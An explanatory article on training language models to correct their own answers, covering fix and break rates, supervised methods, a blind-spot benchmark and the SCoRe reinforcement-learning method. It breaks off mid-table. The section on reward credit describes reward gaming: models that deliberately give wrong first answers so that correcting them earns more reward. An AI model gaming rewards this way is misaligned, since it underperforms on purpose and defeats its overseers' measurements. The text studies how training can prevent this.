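# Training language models to correct themselves with reinforcement learning and learned critics

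## What self-correction is and how to measure it

Self-correction means that a large language model finds and fixes an error in its own output. For example, a model might solve an equation, reread its solution, notice a wrong sign and give a new answer. Models often leave such errors uncorrected, and when asked to check their work, they may change a right answer to a wrong one. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to teach models this skill with corrected examples, rewards for better second answers, and separate models that write critiques.

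If a model can correct its own answer, why did it not give the correct one in the first place? One possible reason is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. How far this holds depends on the task, and much of the disagreement in this field stems from that question.

### How a model writes and how training changes it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the model gives a probability for each possible next token, based on all the tokens before it. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore produce different answers. Because this process never deletes earlier tokens, the model can correct itself only by producing more text, either later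 in the same answer or in a second answer after a new instruction.

Pretraining, the first and longest phase, trains the model to predict a very large body of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) come later. SFT uses questions paired with the desired answers and makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. In RL, the model writes its own outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so no example answers are needed. Researchers call these outputs on-policy data because they come from the model as it currently is. SFT examples often come from people, a stronger model, or an older version of the same model.

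The reward can come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from an ordinary program, in which case it is called verifiable. DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics problems, the program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the model's solution against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because such a program could not easily tell whether a proof was correct.

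A bare reward of 1 or 0 says little until one knows how hard the question was. Earlier RL methods dealt with this by training a second network, about as large as the language model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each output then receives an advantage:

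Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It limits the change by capping the effect of any single update and penalising drift from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If 4 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces the rarer success much more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*,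 count this as a benefit because it concentrates training on problems where better output makes a difference.

In the basic form of GRPO, the reward depends only on the final answer, and every token in an output gets the same advantage. When a model makes an error, catches it and reaches the right answer, the error therefore gets as much credit as the correction. A careful check also loses credit if the output still ends with a wrong answer.

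### Revision with help and without

A model revising its answer may have outside help, such as an error message from a program it wrote, a search result, a calculator, comments from another model, or a person who tells it that the answer is wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without any such help. The model has only the question, its first answer and a general request to look again.

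Most of the improvement from revision can come from outside feedback. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available programming model, revise its solutions to competitive programming problems. Its first attempts solved 7.88% of the problems. It solved 8.36% after criticizing its own code and revising accordingly, and 11.76% when it could also read the results of running the code against tests.

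By 2023 several groups had reported large gains from self-correction through prompting alone. Huang and colleagues re-examined those results using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. As in the earlier work, the model answered, reviewed its answer and then answered again. In two of the earlier studies, including Reflexion, a program had compared each answer with the known solution and ended the loop as soon as the two matched. Under that rule GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. But the rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, a model that tries again only when it is wrong will gain even by guessing.

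Huang and colleagues then withheld the known answers and let the model decide whether to keep its own answer. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.7%, slightly lower than at the start. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Over two rounds on GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

The instruction to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. So Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on Llama-2 and on GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The wording changed the size of the loss, but none of the three prompts produced a gain. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models answered at most 200 questions per test, so a loss of a point or two there is weak evidence. The collapse on CommonSenseQA is stronger evidence because it rests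 on 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models being unable to tell reliably whether their own reasoning was correct.

Another early success, from the 2023 prompting method Self-Refine, had a different flaw, which was an unclear first prompt. In one task, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and Self-Refine raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. But only the feedback made clear that all the concepts had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and a round of Self-Refine then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

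They also pointed out that revision takes several calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate independent answers for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine answers scored 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, similarly found no earlier work in which prompted models corrected themselves successfully across general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it.

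That last exception has since grown in importance. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models with prompting alone. The largest gains came on satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. Both models got slightly worse on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Across the BBEH sub-tasks, gains tended to be larger when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and when the task needed more reasoning (0.54), though language models supplied both ratings.

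The 2023 conclusion that models cannot correct themselves no longer holds in general. On tasks whose answers are easy to check, it seems that a model can fail to find a right answer and still recognise a bad one. On other tasks, it is less clear how much of the gain comes from catching errors, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using equal compute. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also challenges purely intrinsic correction in small models, including ones trained to reason. Its test is deliberately generous, giving the model access to an oracle, a source that has the right answer, because a model that cannot improve even with this help has no prospect of improving alone.

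### Counting what the second answer changes

Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the net change, because revision makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the training method SCoRe, reports both kinds of change for its starting model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, before any training in correction. The model was tested on the competition mathematics problems of the MATH benchmark. The first five figures below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

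| Measure | What it counts | Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | right first answers, out of all problems | 52.6% |
| Second-attempt accuracy | right second answers, out of all problems | 41.4% |
| Difference | second-attempt minus first-attempt accuracy | −11.2 points |
| Share fixed | wrong, then right, out of all problems | 4.6% |
| Share broken | right, then wrong, out of all problems | 15.8% |
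| Fix rate | wrong, then right, out of wrong first answers | 9.7% |
| Break rate | right, then wrong, out of right first answers | 30.0% |

The model's first answers were right on 52.6% of problems. Self-correction fixed wrong answers on 4.6% of problems and broke right ones on 15.8%, so accuracy fell to 41.4%. The first answers were wrong on 47.4% of problems, so the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, is 4.6/47.4, or about 9.7%. The break rate, the share of right answers that it made wrong, is 15.8/52.6, or about 30%.

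The difference between first- and second-attempt accuracy can mislead on its own. It is zero if a model never changes an answer, or if it fixes as many wrong answers as it breaks right ones. It can also grow because the first answers got worse, which leaves more to fix. Showing that training has taught correction requires comparing second-attempt accuracy with the original model's accuracy, and reporting how often the model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones.

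Readers also need to check the denominator of each percentage. Kumar and colleagues give the fixed and broken figures as shares of all problems, as do Stav and colleagues. Xie and colleagues describe theirs as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, but the numbers only add up as shares of all problems (7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 = 8.36). Their self-critique figure of 1.82% "broken" is therefore a break rate of about 23% among the 7.88% of problems that the model initially had right.

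Accuracy can rise even when a model loses most of its right answers. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of all problems, losing about 77% of the answers it first had right. Its accuracy still rose because it fixed 12% of its wrong answers, and there were many more of those. On the SAT problems, the same model fixed about 74% of its wrong answers and broke none of its right ones. Accuracy improved on both tests, but only the SAT result suggests that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

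### When revision pays, and where it ends

We can use the fix rate f and the break rate b to calculate how revision changes any starting accuracy. Xie and colleagues, who set out to train a critic called CTRL, treat repeated revision as a Markov chain with two states, right and wrong, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. They write p_init for the chance that the first answer is right, p_cc for the chance that a right answer stays right, and p_cw for the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Thus p_cw is f, and p_cc is 1 − b.

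If the accuracy before a round is a, the accuracy after it is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The first part counts right answers that survive and the second counts wrong answers that the model repairs. Revision pays when a′ is larger than a, which comes down to

(1 − a)f > ab, or equivalently f/b > a/(1 − a)

Self-correction raises accuracy only if the fix rate divided by the break rate exceeds the odds that the first answer was right. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, those odds were 52.6 to 47.4, or 1.11, while the ratio of fix rate to break rate was only 0.32. The condition becomes harder to meet as models get better. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9 to 1, so a model that breaks 2% of its right answers must fix more than 18% of its wrong ones to improve. This may partly explain why Stav and colleagues saw only modest gains for Gemini Pro, the strongest model in their test.

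Now let the rounds continue with f and b fixed. Accuracy stops moving when the answers broken in each round balance the answers fixed, ab = (1 − a)f. Solving for a gives the limit

L = f / (f + b)

and after t rounds, from a starting accuracy a₀, the accuracy is L + (1 − f − b)ᵗ(a₀ − L). The starting accuracy has no influence on L. It only decides whether the model climbs towards the limit or sinks towards it, so the earlier condition has a simpler form: revision pays as long as accuracy is below L.

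For Gemini 1.5 Flash, L is 0.097/(0.097 + 0.300), or about 24%. Accuracy would fall from 52.6% to 41.4%, then to about 35% and 31%, and would level off near L, at less than half its starting value. The formula also explains the early results with known answers. If a program stops the loop whenever an answer is right, b is zero, and L is 100% for any model that ever corrects a wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues ran simulations from a first accuracy of 10%. Accuracy approaches 33% with their weak critic (p_cc = 0.7, p_cw = 0.15) and 75% with their strong one (p_cc = 0.9, p_cw = 0.3). They also included a case where p_cc equals p_cw, so the previous answer has no effect on the next one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fairly close to this case on Humanity's Last Exam. Its second answer was right about 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% of the time after a wrong one.

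All of this assumes that the rates stay constant from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. However, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, unlike in a conversation that keeps earlier answers in context.

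Another reason to expect drift is that questions differ in difficulty. The easier errors tend to be fixed first, so the wrong answers that remain after a few rounds should be harder to fix than the average at the start. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% and then rose to 41.8%, which does not look like a steady approach to a limit. Fixed rates could produce this pattern only if f and b added up to more than 1. The 24% for Gemini is therefore an extrapolation from one measured round.

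The condition for a single round doesn't require this assumption, and it gives a concrete target for training. If Gemini 1.5 Flash's fix rate stayed at 9.7%, its break rate would have to fall from 30% to below 8.7% for a second attempt to improve accuracy. If its break rate stayed at 30%, it would have to fix more than a third of its wrong answers.

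## Teaching correction by example, and where it falls short

The simplest way to train self-correction is to collect wrong answers followed by right ones and fine-tune the model on them. These examples are easy to produce when a program can check the answers, because the model can generate as many attempts as needed and the program can sort them into right and wrong.

Kumar and colleagues tested two versions of this idea before they turned to RL. For both, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer many MATH problems, then asked it to correct any error and answer again. STaR, adapted from a 2022 method for training a model on its own successful reasoning, keeps only the cases where the model corrected a wrong answer. The model trains on these, produces new attempts and trains again, for three rounds. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right one from the same pool, even if the model never revised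 one into the other, and trains the model for one round.

Neither set of examples includes a case where the model should leave its answer alone, so Kumar and colleagues made a second version of each, adding examples in which both answers were right. They tested all four models on 500 problems. The fix and break rates below are calculated from their figures.

| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Difference | Fix rate | Break rate |
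|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 points | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 points | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR plus right-to-right | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 points | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 points | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT plus right-to-right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 points | 0% | 0% |

Plain STaR made revision more harmful than it had been before training. Adding right-to-right examples cut its break rate from 35% to 4%, but the fix rate also fell by more than half. Pair-SFT did best, but its net gain was only nine answers (27 fixed, 18 broken), which could easily be chance. When right-to-right examples were added to Pair-SFT, revision neither fixed nor broke any of the 500 answers.

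The limited improvement came almost entirely from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. No version raised the fix rate far above the original 9.7%. It is unclear why Pair-SFT changed so few right answers to wrong ones, since its training examples, like STaR's, all went from wrong to right.

### Behaviour collapse and distribution shift

Kumar and colleagues trace these results to two problems. One is behaviour collapse, in which the model gives its best first answer and then hardly changes it. To measure this, they counted the edits needed to turn the first attempt into the second and divided by the combined length of the two. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models made only small edits and often made none.

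This is likely because a revised solution often repeats much of the earlier one, so a model trained with SFT can match most of the example by copying, whether or not it has found the error. But changing even a single number can make a correct solution wrong, which may be how the STaR model edited so little and still turned a third of its right answers into wrong ones.

The other problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples a model trains on and the cases it handles in use. The wrong answers in the training set come from the model before training, but training changes the errors it makes. Kumar and colleagues tracked this during Pair-SFT by testing how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts, a fixed set from the original model and a fresh set from the model in training. The model got better at correcting the fixed set, including slightly better on problems outside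 the training set, but worse at correcting its own attempts.

They found a similar split in programming when they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. After Pair-SFT, the model could repair 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs on the HumanEval benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the untrained model had gained 3 points from revision. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall amounts to three programs and is weak evidence by itself. Still, training improved the model's repair of PaLM 2's programs by 12.5 points without visibly improving its repair of its own.

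One remedy for distribution shift is to keep replacing the examples. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had tried this a few months earlier in *Recursive Introspection*. Their method, RISE, has the current model make several attempts at a problem and pairs those attempts with better answers, which come either from a stronger model or from the best of several new samples by the model itself. The model trains on these pairs, with more weight on higher-scoring answers, and the cycle repeats. Qu and colleagues found that imitating another model's corrections was not enough, partly because the other model's errors differ from the learner's.

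Over five attempts on GSM8K, RISE improved Llama 2 7B by 17.7% and Mistral 7B by 23.9%. These gains do not show intrinsic self-correction, because each new attempt followed a prompt stating that the previous answer was wrong, and the final answer came from either a majority vote over the attempts or a program that stopped at the first correct answer.

Fresh examples also don't prevent behaviour collapse. A model trained on its own latest attempts can still learn to repeat them, which is the problem SCoRe's rewards were designed to solve.

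### A blind spot for the model's own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers a more hopeful result for training by example. Tsui argues that many models can already correct errors but fail to do so on their own output.

To test this, Tsui put the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains both a question, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and a wrong answer, such as 3. In the other, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Chat models receive text with labels marking who is speaking, so the two conditions differ only in the label attached to the error. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

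The blind spot measures the gap between the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. The blind spot is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of the errors planted in grade-school mathematics when they were the user's and 1.9% when they were its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or about 0.97.

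Tsui used three test sets: trivial questions with an obviously wrong answer, grade-school problems with a reasoning error inserted by GPT-4.1, and harder problems with errors from real model solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models not trained for long reasoning. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

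The effect also appears outside mathematics. Tsui tested four of the models on logical deduction and on tracking objects as people swap them, and the average blind spot was 62.8%. It was larger for object tracking (about 78%) than for deduction (about 48%). With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of the user's tracking errors but 9.6% of its own. Both tasks are puzzles with one definite answer, so we can't infer from these results whether the effect extends to essays or advice.

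Tsui's explanation is that models rarely see corrections during fine-tuning, because people who write example answers usually delete their mistakes. Tsui counted words that can signal a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several datasets. In five widely used collections of ordinary example answers, the median answer had none, and 95% of answers had at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and "However" often has nothing to do with an error, but these two factors are unlikely to explain all of it.

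To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short traces from one of the reasoning collections, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, it can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting the user's errors, and this happened on two of the three test sets. But most of the change was real improvement. Recovery from errors planted in the model's own answers rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions, from 1.9% to 36.3% on the grade-school problems and from 2.0% to 23.2% on the harder ones. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had not simply learned more mathematics.

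Tsui also reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, by adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue. "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is, so the models must already have been able to find many of these errors.

The speaker label also seems to affect the model's internal processing. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations in the two conditions, then shifted the activations towards the state for a user's error. With this shift, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 25.8% of the errors planted in its own answers to the grade-school problems, up from 1.9%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

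### Planted errors and natural ones

Tsui found that a few thousand examples greatly improved correction, while Kumar and colleagues found that the same general approach achieved almost nothing. The most important difference between these seemingly contradictory studies is that Tsui planted the errors, whereas Kumar and colleagues measured how well a model corrected its own.

Tsui also tested natural errors. The test took wrong answers that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had given and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the model that gave it as if the user had written it. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. It is also a rough guide to the gain from removing the blind spot alone, because a model that treated its own errors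 exactly as it treats a user's would still miss about nine in ten of these.

Models catch fewer of their natural errors than planted ones partly because they tend to go wrong on problems that are hard for them. But even without the olympiad-level problems, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 12.4% of its natural errors in mathematics, compared with 65.2% of the planted ones in grade-school problems. Recalculating a step usually exposes a planted error, because the model would have written something different, but it may well reproduce an error the model made itself.

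Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted errors with errors made by models. They fine-tuned three small models on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions they planted one to four errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the right step. They left the wrong steps out of the training objective, so the models did not learn to make them. To test each model, they cut off solutions just after the first error and let the model continue. The error was either planted or made by a copy of the model trained only on clean solutions.

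On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original error.

To test whether the planted errors were realistic, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each solution. For every model, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared exactly among the planted ones. The models had therefore trained on the right kinds of error but still failed when those errors came from a model's own reasoning. These were toy tasks and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to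 larger systems. But the conditions favoured the method, because the right next step was always known.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, likewise found that training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial corrections made it restart its answers more often, but not more successfully. However, they tried only one training recipe and tested it while artificially pushing the model off topic.

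An earlier experiment suggests why Tsui's light fine-tuning could work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial school problems. Models that saw wrong steps followed immediately by corrections during pretraining became more accurate than models that saw the same amount of error-free text, even when about half of the steps had an error inserted before them. But when pretraining had been error-free, adding such examples later with LoRA brought no significant improvement. Those models improved only when all their weights were retrained on enough examples. Models learned to detect errors far more easily, reaching over 99% accuracy after a very small update.

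Unlike those models, Llama 3.1 had learned from ordinary human text, which contains many examples of people correcting one another. LoRA may have worked for Tsui because it only had to bring out a skill the model already had. This explanation fits the effect of "Wait" and the modest share of natural errors that the models could catch under any label.

Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so a model that treated everything it wrote as suspect would score no worse for it. The benchmark measures something like how often a model fixes wrong answers, but not how often it breaks right ones. Plain STaR failed by breaking right answers, and "Wait" might lead a model to do the same.

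The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Tsui's results suggest that a few thousand examples can get a model to state corrections it is already able to make, while those of Kumar and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues suggest that examples help much less with errors from the model's own reasoning. Tsui tested natural errors only on models without the extra fine-tuning, so we do not know how many of its own errors the fine-tuned Llama would catch, or how many right answers it would change to wrong ones.

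## Rewarding a better second answer: reinforcement learning over several attempts

In RL, the model always trains on answers it has just written. This removes the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found in training by example, but it does not remove behaviour collapse.

### Why ordinary RL also collapses

Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, in which the model answered a MATH problem, received a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error, and answered again. The reward was 1 if the second answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the first. Training improved both answers but did not widen the gap between them, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

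A model earns this reward of 1 whether it writes a wrong answer and fixes it or writes the right answer at once and repeats it. Repeating is probably easier to learn, because it does not require finding an error, and because the same weights write both answers, so most of what improves the second attempt also improves the first. The training problems recur, so the model can even memorize some of their answers. That does not help with a new problem, where the ability to find an error would. Once the model rarely changes an answer, it produces few successful corrections for RL to reinforce, so it is unlikely to learn to correct itself later.

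### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe first trains the second answer while holding the first one still. This is Stage I, and it maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ · KL₁

Here r(y₂) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL₁ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the first answer, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kumar and colleagues set its weight β₂ to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, compared with 0.01 for the general penalty on drift. Because this penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, including their mistakes, the model can raise its reward only by doing better on the second attempt. This stage holds back the first answers, even though improving them would also lead to better second ones, because its only aim is to get the model used to changing its answers.

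Stage II starts from that model, lets the first answer improve as well, and adds a bonus for progress:

r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α(r(y₂) − r(y₁))

The small penalty on drift still applies. Kumar and colleagues used α = 10, which gives the following rewards before that penalty.

| First answer → second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
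| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Which answer gets the credit

The sums in the last column would be dangerous as a training signal for the first answer. A wrong answer that the model then fixes earns 11 in total, while a right answer that it keeps earns only 2. In general the totals are 1 + α and 2, so with any α above 1 the most profitable behaviour would be to start with a deliberate, easily fixed mistake. Rearranging the sum shows why:

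r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α(r(y₂) − r(y₁)) = (1 − α)r(y₁) + (1 + α)r(y₂)

When α is above 1, a right first answer lowers the total. A wrong first answer could lead to a higher total on average even if the mistake were not easy to fix. At the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's fix and break rates, a right first answer would lead to an average total of −1.3 (0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 9), and a wrong one to about +1.1 (0.097 × 11).

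Kumar and colleagues avoid this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, a detail they give in an appendix. The first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the bonus affects only the second. They also tried passing 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first, with α = 1, and the model again learned not to change its answers. In that setup, the first answer's correctness has a weight of 1 − 0.8α, which is 0.2 for α = 1 and would have been −7 for α = 10.

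Separate credit also changes what the bonus does. After a wrong first answer, the second earns 11 if right and 0 if wrong. After a right first answer, it earns 1 if right and −10 if wrong. In both cases, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, and on average an RL update depends only on that difference. The bonus therefore has the same average effect as multiplying the second answer's reward by 11. Individual updates differ, because large rewards occur only when an answer changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. But much of what Kumar and colleagues describe as a reward for progress may just be a heavier weight on the second attempt.

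The results show little sign that SCoRe taught the model to give worse first answers. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two of the 164 problems.

In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), Ding, Qiu and colleagues describe what can happen when the first and second answers don't get separate credit. Their model, which works with images and text, wrote a first answer, a marker and a second answer in one response, and a single reward covered all of it. A wrong answer followed by a right one earned 1.0, and two right answers earned 0.75. After about 200 training steps, the model would reason correctly, state a wrong first answer anyway, and then trivially correct it. Its overall reasoning eventually got worse. When they rewarded only the final answer, they saw the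 usual collapse, with nearly identical accuracy before and after the marker.

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), Cho, Kang and colleagues found the same two failures in programming. A reward of r(y₂) − r(y₁) taught the model to lower its first score, and a reward of r(y₂) alone tied the two answers together. As a compromise, they used r(y₂) − 0.5r(y₁) and gave credit to both answers. In principle, this still rewards fixing a wrong answer (1) more than keeping a right one (0.5). But starting with a wrong answer increases the expected reward only if the model can fix nearly half of its errors, and their trained model fixed about 20%. The compromise may stop working if models get better at correction or learn to start with errors that are easy to fix.

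### Results on mathematics and programming

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming. The fix and break rates below are calculated from their figures.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
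| HumanEval, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

Revision lowered accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Most of the 15.6-point improvement reported in the paper came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 points. The share where revision corrected a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, which accounts for the other 1.2.

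On HumanEval, by contrast, training raised the gain from revision by 9.2 points, with 7.3 coming from extra fixes and 1.9 from fewer broken answers. The test is small, and the extra fixes amount to 25 repaired programs instead of 13, but this is better evidence that the model learned to correct errors. The original model had also broken right answers much less often here, so there was less to gain from leaving them alone.

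SCoRe repaired 60.6% of the faulty PaLM 2 programs, only slightly more than Pair-SFT. Its advantage was in revising the model's own programs, where it gained 12.2 points and Pair-SFT gained none.

Most of the successful revisions shown in the paper are modest. One problem required finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model first answered 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder, and correctly got 3. Kumar and colleagues note that the model was especially good at revising calculations and tended to write out more steps the second time.

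They also removed parts of the method one at a time, again on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 points |
| RL on a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 points |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 points |
| STaR instead of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 points |

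Single-attempt RL is the most useful comparison. It gave the best first answers, at 61.8%, so training the model to make a second attempt added 2.6 points to what ordinary RL achieves with one answer. Without Stage I, the second answer was no better than that single answer. These differences are small for a test of 500 problems. For instance, removing the bonus led to nine fewer correct answers.

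Combining revision with majority voting improved SCoRe's accuracy more than voting alone when both used 32 generated answers per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 answers, revising each once, and voting over the revised answers raised it by 10.5 points.

Further revisions helped much less than the first. If the fix and break rates in the table stayed constant, accuracy would reach about 68% on the third attempt and 71% on the fourth, and would eventually approach 86%. Kumar and colleagues gave the model ten attempts, and accuracy rose only slightly after the second, then levelled off. They had trained the model on one round of revision and suspect that the answers it revises in later rounds are unlike those in training. The remaining errors are probably also harder to fix.

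Training used one fixed revision instruction, so the skill could have depended on that instruction's wording. Cho and colleagues tested this for their own method with five rephrased instructions, and second-attempt accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on average. A more serious limitation is that every reward here comes from a reference answer or unit tests, so the results are little evidence of how well these methods would work on essays, advice or other work that a program can't mark.

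### SCoRe on open models

Google has not released SCoRe's code, so other groups had to rebuild it. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues rebuilt it for *PAG* (2025), their own method, in which the model checks its answer and revises only if it finds an error. They trained three open models. The first two columns of results below are for MATH, and the last is an average over four mathematics tests. Each cell gives accuracy before and after revision.

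| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% |
| RL on a single attempt | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
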